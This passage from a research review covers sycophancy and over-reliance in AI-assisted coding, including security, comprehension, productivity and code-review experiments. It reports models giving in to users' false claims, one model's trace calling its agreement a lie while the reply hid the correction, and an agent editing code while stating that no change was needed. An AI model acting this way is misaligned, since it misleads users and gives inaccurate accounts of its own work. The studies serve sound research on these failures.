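To measure beliefs, Bo and colleagues had the students rate 12 statements about each program before and after the session, on a scale from confidently false to confidently true. Wrong beliefs weakened significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot and did not change significantly with the sycophantic one. The data therefore show that the sycophantic chatbot failed to correct misconceptions, although Bo and colleagues describe this as reinforcement in the title of their results section. Because no group worked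 without a chatbot, the study can't show whether the students would have given up these beliefs on their own. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but how firmly the students held them did, and the loss was smaller among those who used chatbots more in daily life.

Most students (17 of 24, or 71%) noticed no difference in sycophancy between the two chatbots. Five of these noticed other differences, such as in formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed. The students did sense that the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and that their model had improved more with it.

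The sample was small, and Bo and colleagues gave the chatbots a list of the user's misconceptions, which ordinary chatbots don't receive. This probably made one chatbot more corrective than a normal assistant and the other more compliant. They acknowledge that this may have amplified the effect, as may encouraging students to start from a theory. In pilot sessions, students who just asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot also gave less accurate answers to misconceived questions, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of hearing agreement from the harm of receiving bad advice.

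### How easily current models give way

Rates of sycophancy vary widely because researchers measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between regressive sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user, and progressive sycophancy, in which it abandons an incorrect one. Other tests in the same work measure how often a model repeats the user's political or philosophical opinions or protects the user's self-image, cases where there may be no right answer.

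Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The other changes corrected wrong answers, though a model that gives in to every objection will also correct itself whenever the user is right.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured what happens when the user keeps objecting. They had one model play a user who is sure of something false and who never concedes. It read each reply and produced a new argument, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse only if the model under test asserted the false claim as a general truth, so partial concessions did not count. These are the results for 100 questions with a false assumption built in:

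| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

The figures include between 2% and 8% of questions on which the model failed to give the correct position at the start. The models gave way less often on 100 questions that rested on a social stereotype, where the rates after 25 turns ranged from 20% to 62%. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its score. A human independently labelled 100 of the turns and agreed with its verdicts on 88.

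Few developers would argue a point 25 times, so the five-turn column better represents an ordinary disagreement. Its figures are still high, and a user who is confidently wrong about a bug may well push back four times.

When the models came to agree with a false claim, their reasoning trace, the working text a model generates before it replies, often still contained the correct answer. Tang and colleagues found it there in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the trace was readable. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro maintained for 11 turns that the sensors detect metal, then agreed with the user on the twelfth. Its trace described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply contained none. A user who sees only the reply cannot tell this from a real change of assessment.

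Training on users' approval is one likely cause of sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues report that the company attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Customers may not push companies to correct this. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers about personal conflicts made people less willing to repair the conflict but more trusting of the model.

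### Coding agents that keep editing

A coding agent can go along with a user's mistaken belief by changing the code. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied this with refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. They chose 60 Java projects already in good shape: 50 short solutions to standard programming problems and 10 highly graded student assignments. A simulated developer then asked an agent to refactor each project ten times in a row, without saying what was wrong or where. They ran two agents, Codex and Claude Code, with five models between them, for 3,000 turns in total.

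The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, about 15%. Most of the gain in quality came from the first pass. After that, complexity measures levelled off while the parts of the code became more dependent on one another. On the short solutions, the edits the agents made before first stopping totalled 8 to 31 times the length of the original program, depending on the model. These multiples are large partly because the programs were tiny. On the student assignments, which were about 1,400 to 2,100 lines long, the edits totalled 47% to 88% of the original length.

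A model that declined to make more edits could still resume if the requests continued. Claude Opus 4.8 declined soonest on the short solutions, after about three turns on average, but after further requests it made additional edits totaling nearly seven times the size of the original program.

Jiang and colleagues also report that Opus edited the student assignments in 71.7% of the turns in which it stated that no change was needed. This figure is less reliable, because they found such statements with a keyword search and tested the search by how well it picked out turns without edits. By that test, roughly 170 turns with an edit were search errors, but they report the same turns as contradictions between what the agent wrote and what it did. Some of them probably are contradictions, but the published figures don't show how many.

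Some of this may not be sycophancy, because the simulated developer asked for more refactoring every time, and carrying out an instruction is different from endorsing a false belief. Jiang and colleagues chose this user as a worst case, but the editing continued with more specific requests in the style of experienced developers, and on large open-source projects.

The link to users' beliefs is an inference, since no human took part. A novice who asks for another round of cleaning up may vaguely suspect that the code is still bad. If the agent responds with 200 changes, the novice has a reason to believe it and to ask again. An experienced developer can see that the changes achieve little, but has to spend time reading them.

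### Accepting only the advice that fits

A user can keep a mistaken belief even when the assistant is independent and accurate, by following its advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, including stereotypes. This tendency is called selective adherence, and it resembles the confirmation bias that researchers have observed in developers at work.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to patrol. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust. This suggests that officers can resist a bad recommendation, but may also reject a fair one that would correct their own unfair judgement.

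Suppose an officer chooses between two districts and is right 70% of the time, while the system is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree they are right about 90% of the time. If the officer follows the system only when it agrees, no decision changes, so accuracy stays at 70%, although following the system every time would raise it to 80%. The officer rejects the system's advice in all of the cases where it would help, the 24% in which the system is right and the officer is wrong. In another 6% of cases both are wrong, and their agreement gives the officer good reason to feel about 90% sure.

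The same stubbornness would be sensible with a system that is right only 60% of the time. People whose knowledge of their work makes them more accurate than the tool should often overrule it, so researchers need to know how accurate both are before they call selective adherence a mistake. Researchers also need to know what people would have decided without the tool, because someone who chooses the recommended district may have been going there anyway.

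Other experiments have avoided part of this difficulty by changing a detail that should be irrelevant. In two studies, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions.

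The null result counts against the idea that people give an algorithm more authority than a human expert, but it does not rule out automation bias. People who trust both too much would produce the same result. Nor does it contradict Skitka's flight simulator experiment, which compared people who had an aid with people who had none.

Selective adherence and automation bias can also occur in the same person. One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment believed that the income model could not be overfitting (fitting its training data too closely) because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that the model was overfitting. The student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. A tool that corrects its users risks losing their trust when it is most useful, and a company that trains the tool on their ratings will have trouble avoiding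 this.

### Biased judgements that come back stronger

An AI system can also give its users a new bias or strengthen a slight one. Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced this in stages in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They briefly showed 50 people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

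The increase came from noise in the answers. The participants were right only 63% of the time, so the faces did not reliably indicate the labels the network had to predict. When a network cannot tell which label a picture will have, its best strategy is to choose the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two more sets of labels, each with 53% marked "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network reproduced the bias without increasing it. When the labels were random, the network answered "more sad" every time.

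This amplification depends on the network giving only its most likely answer. A network that reported a 53% probability of "more sad", or answered "more sad" at random 53% of the time, would have reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" about 50% of the time. In the last of six blocks of trials, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned the bias rather than copied individual answers. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers, the bias neither grew nor spread to the next group.

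Both the network's consistency and its reputation contributed to how much of the bias people learned. Those who believed that its answers came from another person learned less, reaching 55%. When the associate disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI, but 11% of the time if they knew it was a person.

Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that always gave the correct figure reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, although they again answered before seeing its figure. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points in 30 trials, so most of its bias did not transfer. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them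 more, but the two had the same measured influence.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men. After seeing a selection of these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. A similar shift would matter to a recruiter who works with biased hiring recommendations, though participants in this experiment were not making hiring decisions and had no information about qualifications.

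These experiments cover one cycle of the feedback loop. Nobody trained a new network on the second group's answers, so the continued escalation that Glickman and Sharot describe is plausible but untested. They also did not test how long the learned bias lasts. People who judged the faces without an AI tended to correct their initial lean towards "more sad" after the first block, and users might do the same once they stopped seeing the network's answers.

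None of the experiments involved code, but the mechanism could apply to AI reviewers that learn from past reviews. Suppose human reviewers comment on only one in ten time-zone errors, and nothing in the code predicts which one. A system that reproduces the most likely human response will comment on none of them. Developers who work with it then see fewer such comments and have less reason to think of time zones themselves. A team that evaluates the system against the team's own past reviews would score it as right on nine in ten of these errors.

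## Experiments on writing code with an assistant

When a developer accepts a bad suggestion, researchers can find it in the code. They can therefore set the same programming task with and without an assistant, inspect the programs, and ask the developers how good they think their work is.

People can write worse programs with an assistant without having checked less. Suppose developers working alone write an insecure program 30% of the time, and the assistant's first answer is insecure 50% of the time. If developers find and fix a fifth of the insecure answers, 40% of their programs will be insecure. Their checking improved the assistant's code, but the result is still worse than what they would have written alone. To separate the effect of a weak model from that of weak checking, an experiment has to record how the model does by itself and what people do with its wrong answers, but most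 of the experiments on writing code record neither.

### The first assistants and security

An early experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, used Codex, at that time an OpenAI model for writing code and not the agent that now has the name. The researchers randomly gave 33 people access to it and had 14 others work without it. About 85% were students. Everyone could search the web, and had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped because its wording was too vague. These are the shares of people who wrote a secure program for the other five:

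| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

None of the secure C programs in that group fully did what the task asked, so the C result is not evidence in the assistant's favour.

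Each person in the group without the assistant counts for about seven percentage points, so a few people can account for a large difference between the groups. On the signing task, one of 33 people with the assistant wrote a secure program, compared with three of 14 without it. Differences on several tasks were significant in simple tests. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for programming experience and security training, people with the assistant had about half the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the database task, they report that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the unassisted group left their program open to SQL injection, an attack in which the database runs a user's input as a command. However, their table lists 21% for the unassisted group, and with that figure the difference would not be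 significant.

People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Some of the more striking comparisons are based on very few people. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure programs with the assistant rated the programs' security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who wrote them without it, but only two people in the unassisted group wrote insecure programs.

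The recordings suggest how participants came to accept insecure suggestions. One participant received signing code that worked but was insecure and lacked a line needed to load a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, tested whether the code gave correct results but not whether it was secure, and submitted it when the tests passed. Codex often used libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure, and all participants had a browser in which they could have looked this up. Jovchevski and colleagues require that such contrary evidence be available for a case to count as automation bias, and the participants who never looked at it showed the weak form.

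Perry and colleagues watched the recordings and traced each mistake to the assistant, the internet or the user. This method identifies wrong suggestions that people kept but not those they rejected, so it can't show how often people accepted the assistant's errors.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, came closer to such a measure and found little harm. They randomly assigned computer science students to work with or without an autocomplete assistant, which ran on an older and smaller Codex model. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, where memory errors are easy to make and often dangerous. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 from each group. Three of the researchers read all of it for security bugs without knowing which group had written it.

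The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line of code. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assisted group's rate could be more than 10% higher than the other group's. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). They conclude that the assistant introduced no new security risks, which is more than this test can support. The result also depends on the measure, since the assisted group had slightly more severe bugs per compiling function (2.21 against 2.09).

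They also had Codex write the whole program by itself and audited five of the resulting programs, which contained 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function. The model was about as error-prone as the students on this task, so accepting its code could do little harm. Consistent with this, suggestions accounted for 36% of the bugs and 34% of the code in the assisted group.

Sandoval and colleagues counted the faulty suggestions given to the 24 assisted students whose finished code contained one kind of bug, in which a program keeps using memory that it may already have released. These students received 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53 of them, or 23%. For 17 of the 24, the bug appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their own file. One student saw it in 69 suggestions, accepted five and ended up with four copies. The count covers known AI errors and how students responded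 to them, but it leaves out students who avoided the bug. The bug was more common in the assisted group than in the unassisted group, which is some evidence that these suggestions misled people.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. The one task on which Perry's participants did no worse with the assistant was in C, the language used in the other experiment. On the other tasks, people could find secure methods online that Codex tended not to offer. For example, some participants without the assistant learned how to restrict file access properly by searching the web.

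### Security with later tools

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment with freelance developers. They assigned each developer to use no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Everyone had to write the Python code that let users of a web application register, log in, and add and delete links on a list, and was told to pay attention to security. Of the 189 who finished, the researchers excluded 30 for using the wrong tools or none, which left 53 in each group.

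Each program could earn one point for storing passwords safely and one for each of four common weaknesses it avoided. Jost and colleagues scored only the 138 programs that worked.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers with security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| Developers without it | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
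| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Open to cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.077 overall). The comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came closest (p = 0.065). The results are weak evidence of a benefit and show no sign of the harm that Perry's group found with Codex.

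Gemini seems to have helped most with weaknesses that developers already had in mind. Nineteen participants mentioned taking steps against SQL injection, and several described asking Gemini about password storage. Only four mentioned cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send a request the user never intended. Nearly every program was vulnerable to it, with or without AI. Gemini did not correct this blind spot, though the study provides no evidence that Gemini made it worse.

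More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Jost and colleagues report that about five more years of programming raised the odds of passing each security check, by 43% according to their text and 23% according to their table of results. Both figures are statistically significant, but the simple correlation between experience and score was only 0.2. They conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience. In the same table, though, paid Gemini is associated with a 54% increase in the odds, a larger increase than for the five years. That estimate is less certain, but it makes the study a poor basis for ranking experience above the tool.

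Developers with security experience, which could mean anything from a course to a job at a security company, unexpectedly scored lower on average than those without it (1.95 against 2.20). The p-values in the text and the table again differ (0.058 and 0.151), but neither is significant. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background were overconfident and paid less attention. If so, the gap should also appear among those who worked without AI, but their scores are practically identical with or without security experience. Almost all of the gap comes from the paid version, where developers without security experience scored 2.68 and those with it scored 2.00.

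Perhaps the less experienced developers used Gemini's answers unchanged, while the more experienced ones replaced some of them with something worse. One participant with the free version trusted the code because they did not know enough to judge it. If so, the experienced developers showed under-reliance, and deference helped because the tool was better than its users at some of the checks. But the comparison involves only 50 people, and in a rough test the gap is only borderline significant, even before correcting for the other comparisons in the table. The researchers also had no record of the prompts or answers, so they cannot show how often Gemini was wrong or who followed it when it was.

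Professionals did no better in a test by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They gave 44 freelance developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, and one without AI. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail inbox with permission. Copilot greatly helped developers get the programs working. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

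None of the programs was fully secure. For example, all 22 developers who used Copilot for the encrypted connection, and all 22 who worked without it, failed to check that the server's certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach. Because everyone working without Copilot made this mistake, the experiment could not show whether automation bias makes it more likely.

The Copilot study is more informative about whether developers could judge the security of their own work. Developers disagreed that their solution was secure in eight of the 44 tasks they did without Copilot and three of the 44 they did with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and most developers failed to recognise the problem either way. In the Gemini study, developers in all three groups rated the security of their work at between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7, though the programs passed only about two of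 the five checks. Overconfidence about security was therefore common without AI, and the evidence that assistants increase it comes mainly from the Codex experiment.

The developers could have found some of these faults by asking Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the conversations and asked it to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected the use of outdated or unspecified encryption standards in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing certificate check in 42%. Its responses for the Gmail task didn't mention several of the protections that the programs lacked. During the experiment, only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, although all of them knew that the researchers would assess security.

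Codex often suggested insecure code where a web search would have found something better, while Gemini and the GPT-4o version of Copilot did no measurable harm to security and may have improved it slightly. Better models should continue to make fewer errors, so these results date quickly in that respect. Their effect on people's checking is much less clear, since a developer who tests only whether the code works will accept a rare insecure suggestion as readily as a common one. The four security experiments also used autocomplete or chat, which show the developer code in small pieces, whereas an agent that writes the whole program gives its user fewer occasions to check the code.

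### Maintaining and explaining the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily developers can change code that someone else wrote with AI. The experiment took place in late 2024 with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a Java web application with AI and others did so without it. Most of those with AI used Copilot or a chat tool, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. In the second phase, new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

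Using AI in the first phase cut the median time by 30.7%. Habitual users gained more, with an average speedup of 55.9%. The developers in the second phase were slightly faster when they inherited code written with AI, and their finished programs scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, which marks programs down for features that make them hard to read. Neither difference was significant overall, but the CodeHealth gain was significant when the original author had been a habitual AI user. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works, though the slight difference in speed also favored code written with AI.

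Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI had made the code harder to work with. They did not plant errors or single out cases in which the AI was wrong, and a program that is easy to extend can still contain a hidden fault. Their comparison also does not show how well the original developers understood the code they had submitted.

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question with six runs of an experiment in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. The 69 participants were mostly students, with eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, and had 75 minutes for each task. Afterwards, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the code the participant had just produced, such as where the program did something or what would happen if part of it changed. Participants had up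 to 20 minutes to answer and could look only at their code.

People completed a median of 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 11) in a statistical model that adjusted for experience, the task and program length. Martin-Lopez and colleagues call this reduction a loss of code ownership. People with AI also switched between files more than twice as often while answering, which suggests that they remembered less about where things were. AI appeared to shorten coding time and lengthen answering time, but neither effect held up in stricter analyses.

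The share of correct answers fell most where AI helped most with the task. Twelve master's students had to write or adapt tests for an existing program. Among those who wrote a set of tests from scratch, AI raised the median completeness from 42.5% to 100% but lowered the average share of correct answers from 93% to 55%. These groups were very small. For undergraduates, AI made almost no difference to the answers.

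The researchers chose tasks that AI does well, so the experiment shows little about how people handle its mistakes. Poor understanding could plausibly still lead to over-reliance. A developer who doesn't know where a program saves its scores will have trouble noticing that it saves the wrong ones, much as Bainbridge's plant operators struggled without a mental picture of the plant. However, the comparison between people who used AI and those who didn't is slightly biased against AI, because the people who used it had more finished features to answer questions about.

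The same concern applies to skills that developers have not yet learned. In a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and were not significantly faster at the original task. The difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), though the sample was small.

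How people used the assistant seemed to matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the losses occurred among developers who delegated the work, while those who engaged with the assistant's answers still learned most of what they would have without it. The developers chose how to work, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the library or already struggling. The same review describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores. The gains were concentrated among those who chose to ask it for explanations.

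Shen and Tamkin's result does not isolate the effect of wrong AI answers either. If it holds more widely, it would affect over-reliance later, when the developer has to judge code that uses the library. In terms of the model by Huang and colleagues, delegating work now lowers the developer's checking skill, which determines whether later delegation does harm.

### Developers' beliefs about their speed

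Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that developers were badly mistaken about their own tools. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models between February and June 2025.

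The work took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten it by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. At these rates, a task that takes two hours by hand would take two hours and 23 minutes with AI, but the developers would believe it had taken 96 minutes.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, with or without AI, so they were not poor judges of their work in general. But developers never see how long the same task would have taken the other way, so they have little chance to correct a mistaken belief about the tool through ordinary experience. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

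The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, most reported making major changes to clean them up, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output, so the trial is not evidence of over-reliance. The quality of the submitted changes looked similar with and without AI. Becker and colleagues measured time and did not count errors that got through, so the trial cannot show how well the checking worked. It does show that developers can reject most of a tool's output and still overestimate how much it helps.

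The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no change, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new recruits.

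METR described these data as an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Bowley's blog commentary *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) explains that the comparison required developers to work without AI, which they had become unwilling to do. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the first half out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will find no effect, although AI saves a quarter of the time overall. METR therefore thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the speedup among the missing people and tasks may be much larger than it estimated.

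Some developers told METR that AI had made them much faster. The first trial is a good reason to doubt such reports, and the second could not be used to check them. The second trial also could not show whether the developers who refused to work without AI had come to depend on it or had correctly judged that it saved them time.

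## Experiments on reviewing code

AI can also influence the person who reviews a change. If an AI tool comments on the change before the reviewer reads it, the comments could draw attention away from anything they don't cover. Labeling the code as AI-written could make the reviewer more trusting or more suspicious.

### Starting from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the first effect with 29 developers, all but one of them working professionally at the time, who had an average of 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted a total of 48 defects in the Java and Python versions of six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. About 70% of the defects concerned documentation, structure or efficiency, and the rest were functional errors. One number converter, for example, used base 8 instead of base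 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition they had no AI review. In another they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. In the third they started from a complete review that correctly described every planted defect. The researchers wrote this one themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatic. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. The results cover 72 reviews, 24 in each condition:

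| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
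| Minutes spent (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept, on average, 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The totals in their table give 81%, probably because developers cut a larger share of the longer lists. Neither figure shows over-reliance, because the researchers planted no false comments and do not report how many of ChatGPT's comments were wrong.

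The locations of developers' comments are evidence that starting from an AI review narrowed their attention. Developers without an AI review commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, although the average review covered about as many lines in each condition. In one Java program, three developers working without AI raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues among three developers who started from ChatGPT's review.

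Some of this overlap would arise even if everyone searched the whole program. Suppose two reviewers each comment on 20 lines with none in common, covering 40 in total. If both instead receive the same AI review, keep its comments on 12 lines and each comment on eight more lines that the other does not, they cover 28. They may still have searched the whole program and agreed with the AI's comments. The researchers recorded comments and activity in the code editor, but not eye movements, so the line counts are only an indirect measure of attention.

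The planted defects are a better test. ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of them on average. If developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached 71%. They reached only 50%, so they found about one in seven of the defects that ChatGPT had missed. This looks like many errors of omission.

However, the calculation assumes that the defects ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others. If, at the other extreme, the developers would have found everything on ChatGPT's list without its help, then people working alone would also have found only one in seven of the rest, and the AI review would have done no harm. Tufano and colleagues do not report how often unaided developers found the defects that ChatGPT missed, the comparison needed to tell these cases apart.

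Other evidence on what people and ChatGPT notice suggests that complete overlap is unlikely. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo review 179 real pull requests. It raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, but about 40% of a sample of its additional comments were meaningful. If people and the model also noticed such different things in the experiment, combining them should have produced more than 50%.

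The small sample also makes the result uncertain. In the statistical model of Tufano and colleagues, the odds of finding a planted defect were practically the same with ChatGPT's review as without it, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. From a starting point of 50%, that is a detection rate between 33% and 66%. The hoped-for 71% is just outside this range, but the true range is probably wider because the model treats several answers from one person as independent.

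Developers who used ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found by themselves 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review helped developers report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The two raters' agreement was only modest, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. The conclusion about high-severity issues rests mainly on the planted defects, which ChatGPT's review did not help developers find more of.

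The ChatGPT review didn't save developers time either. Their median review time was slightly longer with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Confidence was about the same in all three conditions, so developers who had found half of the planted defects were nearly as confident as those who had a list of all of them.

Reviewers can also anchor on a location without any AI. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 people, in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came first in the list. They also describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. So a comment can remind reviewers of a kind of error as well as lead them to a place. For example, a good AI comment about time zones might make a reviewer look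 for time-zone errors elsewhere.

### When the AI finds almost everything

No real tool produced complete reviews in 2024, but current AI reviewers come much closer, at least on some tasks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test of twelve current models on hardware designs, in which all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, although they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The complete-review condition therefore gives some idea of how people work with a tool that rarely misses anything.

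Developers given the accurate list of four comments rightly kept practically all of them and added about 5.6 issues of their own. Developers without AI reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted defects, so they also found between five and six other issues. These averages are rough, but they suggest that an accurate list did not make people search less. Developers with the list did comment on fewer different lines, perhaps only because they all started from the same four comments.

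The complete review did not save time, even though it was correct. Developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote the whole review themselves. They could not know that the list was right, and they seem to have checked it. A team would want a reviewer to do this, but the checking removes the time savings that are one of the main reasons for buying the tool.

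The complete-review condition cannot show what people do when a very good tool fails. Its reviews identified every planted defect and contained no false comments, so developers had little opportunity to make an error of either kind. They also used the tool only once, so they had no time to become complacent. A developer who has seen 500 accurate AI reviews may check the next one less carefully than one seeing their first.

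Suppose an AI reviewer finds 90% of defects. If a human reviewer finds half of the rest, they both miss 5% of all defects. If the human finds only one in seven of the rest, as the developers with ChatGPT's review may have done, they both miss 8.6%. Narrowed attention then lets through about 70% more defects. But a human alone would miss 50%, so the team is still far better off with the AI unless the defects they both miss are unusually harmful.

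An AI review probably narrows where reviewers look in the code, particularly when it is long and incomplete like ChatGPT's. This conclusion depends heavily on one small experiment with an old model. Tufano et al. and Crupi et al. both recommend that reviewers read the code before they see the AI's comments, but neither study tested that order.

### When the AI's statement is wrong

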